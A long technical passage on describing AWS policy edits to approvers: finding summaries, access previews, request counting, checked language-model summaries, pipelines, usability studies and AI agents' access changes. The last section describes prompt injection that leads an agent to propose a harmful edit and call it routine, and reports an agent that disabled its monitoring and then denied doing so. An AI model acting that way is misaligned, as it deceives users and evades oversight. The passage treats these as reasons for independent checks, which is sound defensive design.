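| Network B | Network B, unnamed organization | denied | Narrow it |
| Organization 1 | Unnamed network, organization 1 | denied | Narrow it |
| Organization 2 | Unnamed network, organization 2 | allowed | Keep |
| Network B and organization 1 | Network B, organization 1 | allowed | Keep |

The algorithm never checks "network A and organization 1", because the finding for network A already covers it. After six questions to Zelkova, three findings remain. A request can succeed if it comes

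- from network A,
- from organization 2, or
- from organization 1 through network B.

### What the findings guarantee

Backes and colleagues prove that the algorithm's output always has three properties.

**Coverage** means that every request the policy allows belongs to at least one finding. If *P* is the set of allowed requests and *F₁* to *Fₙ* are the sets that the findings describe, then

*P ⊆ F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ*.

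The findings for network A and organization 2 would not cover the example policy by themselves, because they leave out organization 1's requests through network B. Coverage makes the summary sound, so an approver can review the findings one at a time and, if each is acceptable, conclude that the whole policy is too. An approver can't conclude this from reading the policy rule by rule, because a deny rule elsewhere can change what an allow rule does.

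**Irreducibility** means that each finding contains an allowed request that no narrower finding contains. The finding "everyone has access" would cover any policy, but it is reducible here because narrower findings account for all the access. "Network A" is irreducible because it includes a request from organization 3, which neither "network A and organization 1" nor "network A and organization 2" would include. Whether a finding is irreducible depends on which values the policy names, since those determine how narrow a finding can be.

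**Minimality** means that dropping any finding would leave out some requests. A list containing both "network A" and "network A and organization 1" is not minimal, because the first finding already covers every request the second covers.

### Findings that include denied requests

These properties don't require every request in a finding to succeed. Backes and colleagues note in a footnote that the finding for organization 2 includes requests through network B, which the policy denies. An exact statement would be "organization 2, except through network B". AWS left out such exceptions because they make findings harder to judge.

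This is a reasonable tradeoff for someone approving a single policy. The approver can be sure an organization has no access if neither it nor a network that would admit it appears in any finding. If the organization does appear, at least some of the access is real, but the approver can't promise organization 2 that a particular request will work.

The trade is riskier for a preview that summarizes the old and new policies separately and then compares the findings. Consider an illustrative edit to the last rule:

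```
- deny   anyone  if the network is B and the organization is not 1
+ deny   anyone  if the network is B and the organization is neither 1 nor 2
```

The edit allows requests from organization 2 through network B. But the algorithm returns the same three findings for both versions, because the finding for organization 2 already included those requests when the original policy denied them. An approver who compared the two summaries would conclude that nothing had changed.

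Summarizing the difference itself solves this. The algorithm only needs to check whether a group contains any request from a given set, and that set can be the requests that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't, rather than all the requests that one policy allows. For this edit, it would then return one finding, "organization 2 through network B", which is exactly what the edit grants.

### How well the summaries work on real policies

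Backes and colleagues randomly sampled 1,387 policies in use and set aside the 88% that had fewer than ten possible findings. Most real policies are therefore simple enough to summarize easily. The example above would also have been set aside, because its three network values (any, A or B) and three organization values (any, 1 or 2) combine into nine possible findings.

The remaining 165 policies were 56 to 810 lines long. The algorithm took less than 430 milliseconds per finding on all but one policy, where it took 2,267 milliseconds. It returned at most half of the possible findings on 85% of the policies, and at most a fifth on 64%. For the median policy, it made 22% of the possible queries, but for 15% of the policies it had to try every possible finding.

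These ratios show that the method compresses policies, but a reader cares more about how many statements are left. A fifth of 500 possible findings is still 100 statements. The method's speed is less open to doubt, and the analysis can run while somebody is editing a policy.

### Access previews

The algorithm went into service in December 2019 as part of IAM Access Analyzer. Access Analyzer keeps its output short by treating the customer's account or organization as a zone of trust and using these findings to report access from outside it. At first it analyzed only policies already in force. In March 2021, AWS added access previews, which show the findings that a proposed policy would produce. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer now enables you to validate public and cross-account access* (2021), previews cover storage buckets, encryption keys, roles, message queues and stored secrets.

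For a bucket, the user edits the policy in the web console and chooses "Preview" before saving. AWS's *Previewing access in Amazon S3 console* explains that the analysis combines the edited policy with the bucket's other settings, such as Block Public Access and older access lists. Each finding then gets a label. Programs can request the same kind of preview, but the labels differ slightly, as AWS's *Previewing access with IAM Access Analyzer APIs* describes:

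| Effect of the edit | Label in the console | Label for programs |
|---|---|---|
| Introduces outside access | New | New |
| Introduces outside access that a saved rule marks as intended | Archived | New, with the status "Archived" |
| Removes outside access | Resolved | Changed, from "Active" to "Resolved" |
| Leaves outside access as it was | Existing | Unchanged |

The console adds a "Public" badge to any finding that the resource is open to everyone. For the queue edit with ForAllValues, a correct preview would show a new finding for public access, which is a much clearer warning than the one changed word in the text diff.

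Some of the labels are easy to misread:

- **Changed** refers to the status of a finding and not to its content. When an edit alters the permissions or conditions of existing access, AWS generates a new finding. An edit that tightens a condition can therefore produce a finding labeled "New", even though it reduces access.
- **Archived** can mark access that the edit newly grants. The customer's archive rules have classed it as intended in advance, so an approver who hides archived findings could miss a grant that fits an outdated rule.
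- **Existing** and **Unchanged** come from comparing the preview's findings with the current ones. If that comparison works on summaries like the three above, the edit for organization 2 would leave every finding "Unchanged".

A program that previews adding a grant to an existing bucket's access list also has to send the grants it wants to keep. The preview uses the bucket's current value for any setting the program leaves out, but a proposed list of grants replaces the whole current list. If the program sent only the new grant, the preview would show all the others being removed.

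AWS makes a preview's findings available for about 24 hours, so an approver who opens the request two days later needs a saved copy. The console also lets users save the policy without looking at the preview.

Previews cover less than exact comparison does. Their findings concern only access from outside the zone of trust, so a bucket policy that gives every employee in the same account access to the payroll would produce no new finding.

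### Counting the requests

Findings describe the access an edit grants but not how much there is. Quacky, an open-source tool, measures the amount. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, define a policy's permissiveness as the number of requests it allows. For an edit, Quacky makes two counts:

*size of the grant* = number of requests that satisfy "new and not old"

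*size of the revocation* = number of requests that satisfy "old and not new"

Quacky counts requests with a finite-state automaton because asking a solver for them one at a time would take far too long. The automaton is a kind of flowchart for reading a string one character at a time and then accepting or rejecting it. The number of allowed strings equals the number of accepting paths, which a program can calculate without following each one. On one small policy, a solver listed 3,125 requests in 20 minutes, while Quacky counted all 2.2 × 10¹² within a second.

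Wildcards match infinitely many strings, so the user has to set a maximum length, and the count depends heavily on it. In one example from Eiers and colleagues, a bucket policy admits callers by user ID, listing two exact IDs and the pattern "AROAEXAMPLEID:\*". With a limit of 20 characters, Quacky counts about 84 billion allowed IDs, compared with two if the pattern is removed. The larger count comes from the possible ways to fill the six characters left after the colon. In AWS, IDs of this form belong to sessions of a single role, so the count does not represent 84 billion people.

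**A real edit in December 2021.** AWS changed a policy that its automated support systems use and accidentally included s3:GetObject, the action that reads the contents of stored files. A bot that tracks AWS policies published the change, several people raised concerns, and AWS removed the action. Eiers and colleagues counted the storage access in simplified versions of the policy:

| Version | Actions | Requests |
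|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| After the edit | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Corrected, without s3:GetObject | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Without s3:DescribeJob instead | 46 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |

They argue that the counts show differences that a verdict misses. The faulty and corrected versions are both more permissive than the original, so they get the same verdict. But removing the action that reads files lowers the count noticeably, while removing the one that describes a batch job does not.

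The same figures also show why the number of allowed requests is a poor measure of danger. Eiers and colleagues say that s3:GetObject increases this number by almost an order of magnitude, but by their own figures it adds only about 25% to the corrected version's total. The corrected version, which AWS was content to keep, still allows more than 10⁶⁶ times as many requests as the original. An approver who looked only at the totals would have found the versions with and without s3:GetObject almost equally alarming.

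The number of requests counted depends on how many names an action can apply to. File names can be long, so an action on files adds an enormous number of requests. Bucket names have at most 63 characters, so an action on buckets adds far fewer. Permission to rewrite a bucket's access rules would therefore barely change the total, although its holder could make every file in the bucket public.

Counts are more useful when the reader understands the unit, as with the internet addresses that D'Antoni and colleagues count. *Quacky* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) describes separate counts for fields such as actions and resources, and "47 actions instead of 24" is much easier to judge than 10²⁰⁵ requests. If the user supplies a list of existing resources, Quacky can count only those. A preview could then report that an edit opens access to 14 existing buckets.

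Quacky averaged 31 seconds for policies on AWS's virtual servers and under six seconds for every other service tested. That is acceptable for a review but slower than the other methods.

Programs can also use counts. Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan later used them in a method for automatically repairing policies that allow too much.

### Letting a language model write the description

A language model can explain a policy in fluent prose within seconds, so an obvious shortcut is to ask one what an edit does. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) tested how well models understand AWS policies. For each of 587 policies, a model wrote an explanation and predicted whether the policy would allow each of 20 requests, half of which it did allow. A model starting fresh then rebuilt the policy from the explanation alone.

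Reasoning models predicted only 59% to 68% of the answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The rebuilt policies were equivalent to the originals in 36% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. Yet explanations of the original and rebuilt policies had average similarity scores of 91% to 96%, so their wording gave little sign of whether access had changed.

The best model, Grok 3, rebuilt 94% of the policies correctly but predicted only 68% of the answers. A likely reason is that an explanation can restate each rule in turn, which is enough to rebuild the policy without working out the rules' combined effect, which an approver needs to know. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. But a reader still can't tell whether an explanation is correct by its fluency, so the explanation needs a check that doesn't rely on the model.

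Vatsa and colleagues built such a check into a tool called PolicySummarizer, which can describe either one policy or the difference between two:

1. It builds an automaton that accepts exactly the allowed requests or, for an edit, exactly the requests in one direction of the difference.
2. It converts the automaton's resource names into a regular expression, which is exact but often unreadable.
3. A language model writes a simpler expression.
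4. The tool measures how closely the two expressions agree, and returns the exact one if the score is below a threshold that the user sets.

The score divides the number of names that both expressions match by the number that at least one of them matches:

*similarity = |exact ∩ simplified| ÷ |exact ∪ simplified|*

A score of 1 means the expressions match the same names, up to the maximum length, and 0 means they have none in common. In one example, a musician shares songs and lyrics through a policy that combines a broad allow with a deny that has exceptions. The model reduced the exact expression, which has more than 4,000 characters, to two patterns, with a score of 1. One pattern matches files that start with "mp3s/A1/" and end with "mp3", and the other matches files that start with "lyrics/A1/" and end with "txt".

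To test descriptions of edits, Vatsa and colleagues compared original policies with altered versions and kept the best of five attempts by the model:

| | Access granted | Access revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Valid simplified expressions | 340 | 91 |
| Exact matches | 298 (87.6%) | 88 (96.7%) |
| No or negligible overlap | 25 (7.4%) | 3 (3.3%) |
| Mean similarity | 0.894 | 0.967 |

Most descriptions of grants are exactly right, but about one in fourteen has almost nothing to do with the access granted, so the mean of 0.894 does not indicate that all of them are slightly off. Without the check, an approver could not tell which kind they were reading.

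The check makes the output trustworthy but not always readable. With the threshold at 1, which Vatsa and colleagues recommend for high-assurance reviews, 42 of the 340 descriptions of grants would revert to the exact expression. The approver might then have to read thousands of characters of symbols, probably for one of the more complicated edits.

A threshold of 1 also requires exact arithmetic. When two expressions match 10¹⁰⁰ names, leaving out a single file, which could be the payroll, lowers the score so little that ordinary decimal arithmetic rounds it back to 1. Testing directly whether the two expressions are equivalent would avoid the problem.

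The tool describes only resources so far. It could report that an edit grants access to the folder "payroll/", but not who gains access or which actions they can take. Vatsa and colleagues note that the automaton already contains the other parts of each request, so the method could extend to them.

The baseline test shows why the model should start from the exact result. When the model generalized from 1,000 witnesses supplied by a solver for each of 41 policies, the mean similarity was 0.32. With 1,000 samples drawn from the exact expression, it was 0.89. Even a thousand witnesses can therefore mislead if the solver picks unrepresentative ones.

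### One edit in five forms

The support policy shows how much the form of a report affects what an approver would notice. The findings and the prose below are illustrative:

| Form | What the approver reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The new policy is more permissive. | This is equally true of the corrected version. |
| Witness | Support's systems can view a batch job. | The solver could have picked any other new action. |
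| Count | 47 actions instead of 24, and 10²⁰⁵ requests instead of 10¹³⁸ | It doesn't identify the new actions. |
| Findings | One line for each new action, including "read any file in any bucket" | The serious line is somewhere among more than twenty. |
| Prose | Support's systems can now read the contents of your files and see more of your storage settings. | A reader can't tell whether it leaves anything out. |

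The findings are the best basis for a summary, because they are the only form here that covers everything and names the access. Stratified abstraction doesn't shorten the list of findings much, since each new action is a separate fact, and it doesn't rank actions by importance. Somebody has to decide in advance that reading file contents matters more than viewing settings, for example with a list of sensitive actions like the one CheckAccessNotGranted uses.

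The other forms can then support the findings. Irreducibility guarantees that every finding contains at least one allowed request, so the solver can supply a witness for each. A language model can group minor findings into a sentence, provided that a program checks the sentence's scope against the findings and the full list stays available. For the support policy, the result might look like this:

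```
GRANTED   AWS Support's systems can read the contents of any file in any bucket.
          They can also use the other new storage actions listed below.
REVOKED   Nothing.
EXAMPLE   Support's systems download payroll/salaries.csv. Before: denied. After: allowed.
COMPARED  The support policy, old and new. No other policies included.
```

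## Sending the report to an approver and testing whether it is understood

A report on an edit is useful only if it reaches someone who can stop the edit and that person understands it. Getting the report to the right person is mostly a configuration task, and AWS has published a working example. Finding out whether people understand such reports is harder, and the relevant experiments have mixed results.

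### Routing edits through a release pipeline

A release pipeline is a series of programs that check an edit and then apply it. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* suggests that security teams automatically approve policies that meet their standards and look more closely at the rest. A sample pipeline from AWS works in four steps:

1. A developer edits a policy and opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to accept the edit into the main copy of the files.
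2. The pipeline runs CheckNoNewAccess against a reference policy and CheckAccessNotGranted against a list of sensitive actions.
3. If either check fails, the pipeline posts the result as a comment on the pull request.
4. When somebody accepts the edit into the main copy, the pipeline runs both checks again and applies the edit only if both pass.

In the demonstration, a developer adds permission to hand an administrator's role to a service, and also adds "dynamodb:Delete\*", which covers every database action whose name begins with "Delete". Both checks fail, because the reference policy denies handing out sensitive roles and the wildcard covers DeleteTable, which is on the list.

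The sample needs changes before it can route previews. It compares the edit with a reference policy, so an edit that adds access within the permitted limits passes without anyone seeing it. To send every grant to a person, the pipeline also has to compare the edit with the previous version and include every policy layer in that comparison.

The sample also has no step for approving an exception. If a reviewer decides that the new access is justified and accepts the edit, the checks fail again in step 4 and the pipeline doesn't apply the edit. Somebody would have to loosen the reference policy or shorten the list, which would weaken the check for every later edit too. It would be better to let a named person approve one specific access difference and to record that approval with the edit.

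With those changes, the routing could look like this:

| Result of the comparison | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | Applies the edit and saves the result |
| Revokes access only | Replays past requests and asks the owners of any program that would fail |
| Grants ordinary access | Sends the report to the owner of the resource |
| Grants a sensitive action or public access | Sends the report to the security team as well |
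| Unknown | Sends it to a person, with the reason the analysis failed |

An edit that both grants and revokes access needs both kinds of review. Edits to the reference policy and the list of sensitive actions need review too. The sample pipeline keeps both files in a storage bucket, so anyone who can write to that bucket can effectively turn off the checks.

### Unknown results, noise and cost

AWS's checks return FAIL when they can't determine the answer. That is safe, but a developer can't tell whether the policy grants something or the solver failed. A company that writes its own checker should report the two separately, because they call for different responses. If the solver ran out of time, the pipeline can try again with a longer limit or ask about one action at a time. If the program couldn't read one of the policies, somebody with the necessary permission can rerun it. If a rule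 uses a feature the checker can't translate, a person has to read that rule.

The pipeline should never treat "unknown" as a pass. Otherwise, a developer could avoid review by writing a policy too complicated to analyze.

Most noise in these reviews comes from correct findings that require no decision, such as legitimate new permissions and sensitive actions that a policy has allowed for years. One change to a shared template can alter fifty roles in the same way and produce fifty reports. The pipeline can reduce the noise by reporting old problems separately from the changes the edit makes, and by combining identical differences into one report that lists all fifty roles. Hiding whole categories of findings is riskier, since the next serious grant may fall into one of them.

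AWS charges for each check call. Its sample pipeline makes two calls when a developer opens the pull request and two more after someone accepts it, so one edit to one policy needs at least four. Adding the swapped comparison, which detects lost access, would raise that minimum to six. AWS says the pipeline takes a few minutes to run.

Reviewers' time is likely to cost more than the analysis. Suppose a company makes 400 policy edits a month and 100 of them change nobody's access. If those 100 are approved automatically, reviewing the other 300 at five minutes each still takes 25 hours a month. Making the reports quicker to read could therefore save more than making the analysis faster.

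### When other rules change before the edit takes effect

A preview can be correct on Monday and wrong on Thursday. The following example is illustrative and uses the audit logs from earlier, which an organization-wide policy protects from deletion:

| Day | What happens | What the preview shows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | A developer asks to let analysts delete audit logs, and an approver agrees | Nothing granted, because the organization-wide policy blocks deletion |
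| Wednesday | An administrator removes the organization-wide block so that a cleanup program can delete old logs | The cleanup program gains deletion |
| Thursday | The pipeline applies Monday's edit | No new preview |

Analysts can now delete the audit logs, although neither approver saw a report that mentioned it. Both previews were accurate for the rules in force at the time. If *C* stands for all the other rules that apply, the preview really computes

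*granted, given C* = requests that the new policy and *C* together allow, but the old policy and *C* together do not.

Wednesday's change replaced *C*, so Monday's result no longer described what the edit would do.

To guard against this, the pipeline can save a copy of every rule in the comparison, including group memberships, together with the difference that the approver accepted. Just before applying the edit, it collects the rules again. If they are the same, the approval stands. Otherwise, the pipeline recomputes the difference and uses the solver to test whether it contains exactly the same requests as the saved one. The approver gets a new report only if the requests differ.

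Requiring a new approval after every change would be simpler, but rules in a large organization change almost constantly. Approvers would keep seeing the same report and would have good reason to stop reading it. If approvals instead expired after a day, the system would reject many previews that are still correct and accept any that became wrong before the day was over.

There is still a short gap between the last comparison and when the edit takes effect. Applying edits one at a time prevents edits in the same pipeline from interfering with each other, but an administrator can still change a rule by hand during the gap. The pipeline therefore also has to check the result afterwards.

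### Confirming that the applied change matches the approval

After the change, the pipeline fetches the rules actually in force and asks two questions, where *approved(q)* describes the access that the approver accepted:

*extra access:* *live(q)* and not *approved(q)*

*missing access:* *approved(q)* and not *live(q)*

If neither formula can be true, the live rules give exactly the approved access. Comparing the text of the files would be less reliable, because a service may store a policy in a different order or format than the developer wrote.

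The witnesses from the report, which are example requests, provide a second test that doesn't depend on the solver's model of the rules. The example of new access should now succeed, and the example of revoked access should now fail. Testers should send only harmless requests. For instance, they can test permission to delete audit logs by creating a dummy log and trying to delete it. The test may need repeating, since a cloud service can take a little while to spread a new policy to all its servers.

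If the live rules grant more than the approver accepted, it is usually safest to restore the previous policy and then investigate. The pipeline should preview the restoration too, because the old text may not bring back the old access if somebody has changed other rules in the meantime.

### Do people judge access better when they can see the result?

The approver may never have written a policy, and a report that only policy authors can read would not help them. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009), in *Real life challenges in access-control management*, interviewed thirteen administrators of file systems and physical spaces and found that the people who decide on policies are different from those who implement them.

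*Visualization for Access Control Policy Analysis Results Using Multi-level Grids* points out that researchers have concentrated on the analysis rather than on how readers interpret its results. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on Windows file permissions. In 2005, Maxion and Reeder documented how error-prone the standard Windows interface was and presented an alternative called Salmon. Later experiments used the Expandable Grid, a table with users along the top and files down the side. Each colored square shows the effective permission after Windows has combined all the rules, green for allowed and red for denied. The standard interface instead lists the rules, and the user needs three clicks to find the effective permissions.

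Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008) tested the grid on 36 people and reported in *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* that it "vastly outperformed" the Windows XP interface. According to *Visualization* (Endert, 2009), a set of class slides on the study, the participants were engineering undergraduates who worked through 20 tasks, such as viewing a policy, changing it and resolving conflicts.

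However, the grid's designers had also changed how Windows settled conflicts between rules, so that the most recent rule won (Bauer, 2009, *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep*). The 2008 results therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from seeing effective permissions and how much from the new conflict rule.

Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, ran another study to separate the effect of the interface from that of the conflict rule. They gave about ten minutes of training to 54 students from technical subjects, none of whom had been a system administrator. Each student played a teaching assistant who looks after a music department's files, with roughly 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. Eighteen students used the standard Windows interface, 18 used the grid with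 the same Windows rules, and 18 used the grid with a new conflict rule, under which a rule about one person overrides a rule about a group. An answer counted as correct only if the final permissions met the goal and the student had changed nothing else.

| Task | Windows interface, Windows rules | Grid, Windows rules | Grid, specific rule wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lance leaves a group and must not be able to open the gradebook | 0% | 39% | 94% |
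| Charles joins a group and must keep access to four files | 0% | 6% | 56% |
| Kent moves to another group and must lose access to two files | 78% | 88% | 50% |
| Adria leaves a group and must have the same access as her colleagues | 39% | 83% | 61% |
| Jana must gain access to a file that one of her groups denies | 44% | 11% | 89% |
| Pablo must gain access to a file that one of his groups denies | 39% | 22% | 72% |
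| All six | 33% | 42% | 70% |

The first two columns of figures matter most for a preview, because the rules are the same and only the display differs. Seeing effective permissions raised overall accuracy by about eight percentage points, a modest gain, with large differences between tasks.

Lance's task is the most like reviewing an edit. Removing him from a group lets him read the gradebook, because the group's deny rule no longer applies to him and a rule for another of his groups grants access. The change looks as if it can only reduce his access. None of the 18 people with the standard interface completed the task correctly, while seven of the 18 with the grid did. Displaying the result clearly helped, though eleven of the people using the grid still got it wrong with the answer on the screen.

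On Jana's and Pablo's tasks, the grid did worse than the standard interface. Jana belongs to one group that is allowed to open the file and another that is denied, and under Windows rules a deny overrides an allow. A student who clicks her red squares adds an allow rule for her, but the squares stay red because the group's deny still applies. The student has to change the group's rule or remove her from the group. The grid probably scored low partly because clicking a square is the obvious thing to try, and the grid gives little help when that fails.

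The study did not test whether the difference between the two interfaces was statistically significant. With only 18 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as Jana's about 6% of the time, and one as wide as Lance's less than 1% of the time, so the evidence that the grid can help is stronger than the evidence that it can harm.

The new conflict rule made a much bigger difference than the display. *More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011) reported significant differences in five of the six tasks, of up to 78 points. Somebody previewing AWS policies can't get this improvement, because in AWS a deny always wins. But the new rule also let Kent, whom the instructor had demoted from teaching assistant to student, keep his personal permission to read and change the gradebook. Only half the students dealt with this correctly, even though the grid showed it.

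All these tasks required people to change permissions, which is harder than approving or rejecting someone else's change. An approver who sees that Jana is still locked out can send the edit back without knowing how to fix it. The success rates may therefore understate how well people would do at approving changes, but the experiments didn't measure noticing a problem separately from fixing it.

### When checking permissions is a side task

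The students in the Windows experiments knew that their job was to set permissions, but an approver may be reviewing a whole software release in which access is only a small part. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaniea, Bauer and colleagues (2012) studied a situation closer to the approver's. Participants managed photo albums on a website by rotating pictures, correcting titles and answering emails. The emails implied who should be able to see each album, and some albums had the wrong permissions.

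One version of the site showed each album's effective permissions directly under its picture when the user pointed at it. Another showed them in a sidebar, and a third only on a separate settings page. Each version had 11 participants:

| Where the permissions appeared | Permission checks and corrections completed without a reminder |
|---|---|
| Under the picture | 52% |
| In the sidebar | 30% |
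| On a separate page | 24% |

The sidebar was always on the screen but was not significantly better than the separate page. If this carries over to software reviews, a link to a dashboard or a panel at the edge of the page will help little, and the access report should go right beside the changed policy or the approval button. Placing the permissions under the picture significantly helped people remove access that an album should not have given, but it made no significant difference when they had to add access or when the permissions were already right. This placement therefore suits a preview, because a preview's most important job is to expose excess access.

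Participants in all three groups did worse on albums that a researcher had secretly changed after the participants had worked on them. People who have checked something once seem less likely to check it again, which is another reason to have a program detect stale previews.

Small changes in the set-up had large effects on these results. In *Studying Access-Control Usability in the Lab*, Vaniea, Bauer and colleagues describe four versions of the experiment. The photo study above was the second. In the first, every email that mentioned permissions concerned an album with an error, and participants soon realized they were supposed to look for mistakes. Some went through a mental checklist at the end of each task. The third version gave everyone one clear set of rules at the start, and the display made no difference because many participants corrected either every permission error or none.

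In practice runs for the third version, participants got careless around the fifth task and no longer corrected every error. The researchers added an email in which the participant's boss pointed out mistakes, and careless participants immediately paid more attention. Real approvers may handle far more than five edits in a row, and usually nobody tells them what they missed.

### Examples and explanations can mislead

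A report also contains a witness and perhaps the rule responsible for the change. In 2017, Danas, Nelson and colleagues found in *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* that similar aids often failed to help. They studied model finders, programs that produce examples satisfying a logical specification, much as a solver produces a witness.

In one experiment, university students had to fix a program that failed to free memory when pieces of data referred to each other in a loop. Of the 35 students who saw only the smallest possible examples, 28 went back to the tool's ordinary output. Three of the remaining seven found the right fix, and another three handled only the simplest case, in which a piece of data refers to itself, because the smallest examples drew attention to it. Students who saw the largest possible examples did no better; two of the 15 who kept using them found the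 right fix.

A witness in an access report carries the same risk. An approver who sees only the example of the student reading the class roster could decide that the course-folder edit is harmless. The report should give the general statement first, then a witness that illustrates the most serious finding.

Danas and colleagues also compared two ways of highlighting the lines of a specification that cause a result. One marked a set of lines that together force the result, while the other, called provenance, marked only the lines that explain one example.

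| Readers and task | Correct with broad highlighting | Correct with narrow highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Students, choosing a fix | 22 of 28 (79%) | 23 of 35 (66%) |
| Online workers, finding the cause in an address-book puzzle | 9 of 49 (18%) | 25 of 46 (54%) |
| Online workers, finding the cause in a grade-book puzzle | 23 of 53 (43%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

The narrow version clearly helped the online workers, who read simple puzzles in plain English. It may have hurt the students, since six of the 35 who saw it chose a wrong fix, compared with one of the 28 who saw the broad version. Danas and colleagues suspect that the extra line highlighted in the broad version made students think about the specification as a whole.

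The address-book result shows that highlighting a rule does not always make it understood. The narrow version marked only the correct line, yet 46% of the workers chose a different one. These workers had also done better in training than the roughly 40% who were excluded for low scores.

Two other studies suggest additions to the report. *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* found that examples which break the rules can help readers in some settings, while the benefit of showing several examples at once was less clear. An access report could therefore pair a newly allowed request with a similar one that remains denied. *Oops, I Did it Again* tested people who were setting privacy controls on Facebook. Simply alerting them to possible errors was ineffective, but they made significantly fewer errors when the alert came with choices. For the queue edit with ForAllValues, an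 illustrative report with both additions might read:

```
GRANTED       Anyone can send messages to the queue if the request has no aws:SourceArn.
REVOKED       Nothing.
EXAMPLE       An anonymous caller sends a message directly. Before: denied. After: allowed.
STILL DENIED  A message from any AWS source other than "mytopic".
CHOICES       1. Approve the edit as written.
              2. Also require aws:SourceArn to be present. This would grant nothing.
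              3. Reject the edit.
```

The solver can compute the effect of each choice before the approver sees the options. Neither study tested a report like this one, so a company that adopts it should test whether its own approvers read it correctly.

### Testing approvers at their normal work

All the success rates above come from set tasks, mostly with students. None of the experiments measured how often working approvers accept a harmful edit when they have a deadline and a queue of other requests. A company can measure this by placing test edits in the real queue, some with a harmful grant and some without. The pipeline must discard the test edits after the decision so that none can take effect. Approvers should know that such tests happen but not which edits are tests.

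The difficulties in the photo studies suggest how to design the test. Many of the edits should be harmless, or approvers will learn to treat anything unusual as a trap. The wording should be equally strong for harmless and harmful edits, since participants in the second photo study checked permissions more often when an email used firmer language. To compare two forms of report, the company can assign them at random and record wrong approvals, wrong rejections and the time each decision takes. Wrong rejections need to be counted because a report so alarming that people reject everything would produce no wrong approvals.

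For a sample of edits, the company can also ask the approver to predict whether three or four particular requests will succeed after the change, then check the predictions against the solver's results. If an approver predicts correctly but still accepts a harmful edit, the report was clear and the approver's judgment was at fault. Wrong predictions suggest that the report was unclear, even if the final decision was right.

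A small test can't establish that misses are rare. An approver who catches all 20 harmful test edits could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 1% would take about 300 harmful edits with no misses, so a company would probably have to pool results from many approvers over several months.

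## Describing an AI agent's access changes before approval

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a connection to a company's files. It can change who has access to what during ordinary work. For example, an agent asked to fix a broken program may decide that the program needs another permission and propose a policy edit. If the agent needs approval first, the reviewer faces the same decision as someone reviewing a colleague's edit, often with less time and less knowledge of the policy.

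### Agent actions that change access

The comparison methods work the same way whoever wrote the edit, but agents can also change access without touching a policy file:

| Action | What a program must read first | Can it compute the exact difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a cloud policy | Every policy layer that applies, and group memberships | Yes, if the analysis supports all the rules |
| Share a file | The sharing list, access inherited from the folder, group members, limits on outside sharing | Yes for named people and groups, but it can't name those who will get a link |
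| Add a collaborator to a project | The new role, the person's existing access, the project's own rules | Yes for direct access |
| Authorize an app | The permissions the app requests, and everything the user can reach | Often only an upper limit |
| Issue a token | The issuing account's permissions, the token's limits and expiry date | Yes for what the token allows, but not for who will use it |
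| Open a network port | Firewall rules at every level, and which program answers on that port | Yes for who can connect, but not for what they can do next |
| Widen the agent's own permissions | The agent's current rules, and the account it runs under | Yes if the rules list specific operations, but not if they allow any command |

A token is a string that gives access to whoever presents it, and a link that opens a file for anyone works the same way. A report can state exactly which requests will succeed with either one, but it has to describe the principal as "anyone who has this token" or "anyone who has this link".

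An app's access is harder to describe because it usually depends on the user's. Let *U* be the requests the user can make and *S* the requests covered by the permissions the app asks for. If the service limits apps to what their users can do, the app gets at most *U ∩ S*. The prompt "read your files" describes only *S*, but the approver also needs to know that *U* includes, say, requests to read a shared payroll folder. If the user later joins another group, *U* and the app's access both grow without a new prompt.

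Adding a collaborator can grant more access than the role appears to give. Someone who can edit a project's code may be able to make its automated jobs reveal the passwords they use, so the preview has to include indirect access.

Widening an agent's own permissions changes which of its later actions need approval. If an approver lets an agent edit policies without asking, all of that agent's later policy edits will take effect without review. The approval prompt for such a change should therefore list the actions that will no longer need approval.

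### Why the description should not come from the agent

An approver needs to know both the purpose of an edit and its effect. The easiest way to fill an approval prompt is to ask the agent, which will usually give the purpose but can get the effect wrong. Vatsa and colleagues found such errors when they asked models to predict a policy's answers. An agent that misunderstands a policy is likely to make the same mistake in both the edit and the description, so the two would match even though both are wrong.

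An attacker may also have manipulated the agent. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, language models don't reliably separate data from commands, so an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. AWS concludes that security controls should treat the model as untrusted and sit outside it. The same reasoning applies to the agent's descriptions of its changes, since an attacker who gets the agent to propose a harmful edit can also instruct it to describe the edit as routine.

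An AI agent can give a false account of its actions even without an attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a program's monitoring and then told the user it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The agent's explanation is still worth including because the computed difference doesn't show why anyone needs the access. It should appear separately, labeled as the agent's. If the explanation mentions one program and the computed difference lists six, the approver has good reason to hold off on approving the change.

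### From proposed call to approved change

A preview for agents could work in seven steps:

1. A program between the agent and its tools intercepts the proposed call before it runs.
2. The program reads the current rules, using an account that the agent can't control.
3. It applies the edit to a copy of the rules, and a solver computes what the edit grants and revokes.
4. It searches for indirect access under the old and new rules and keeps only the paths that differ.
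5. It summarizes the difference as findings, with the most serious one first.
6. It shows the findings to the approver, followed by the agent's explanation.
7. If the approver agrees, the program checks that the preview isn't stale and then applies the edit it saved in step 1.

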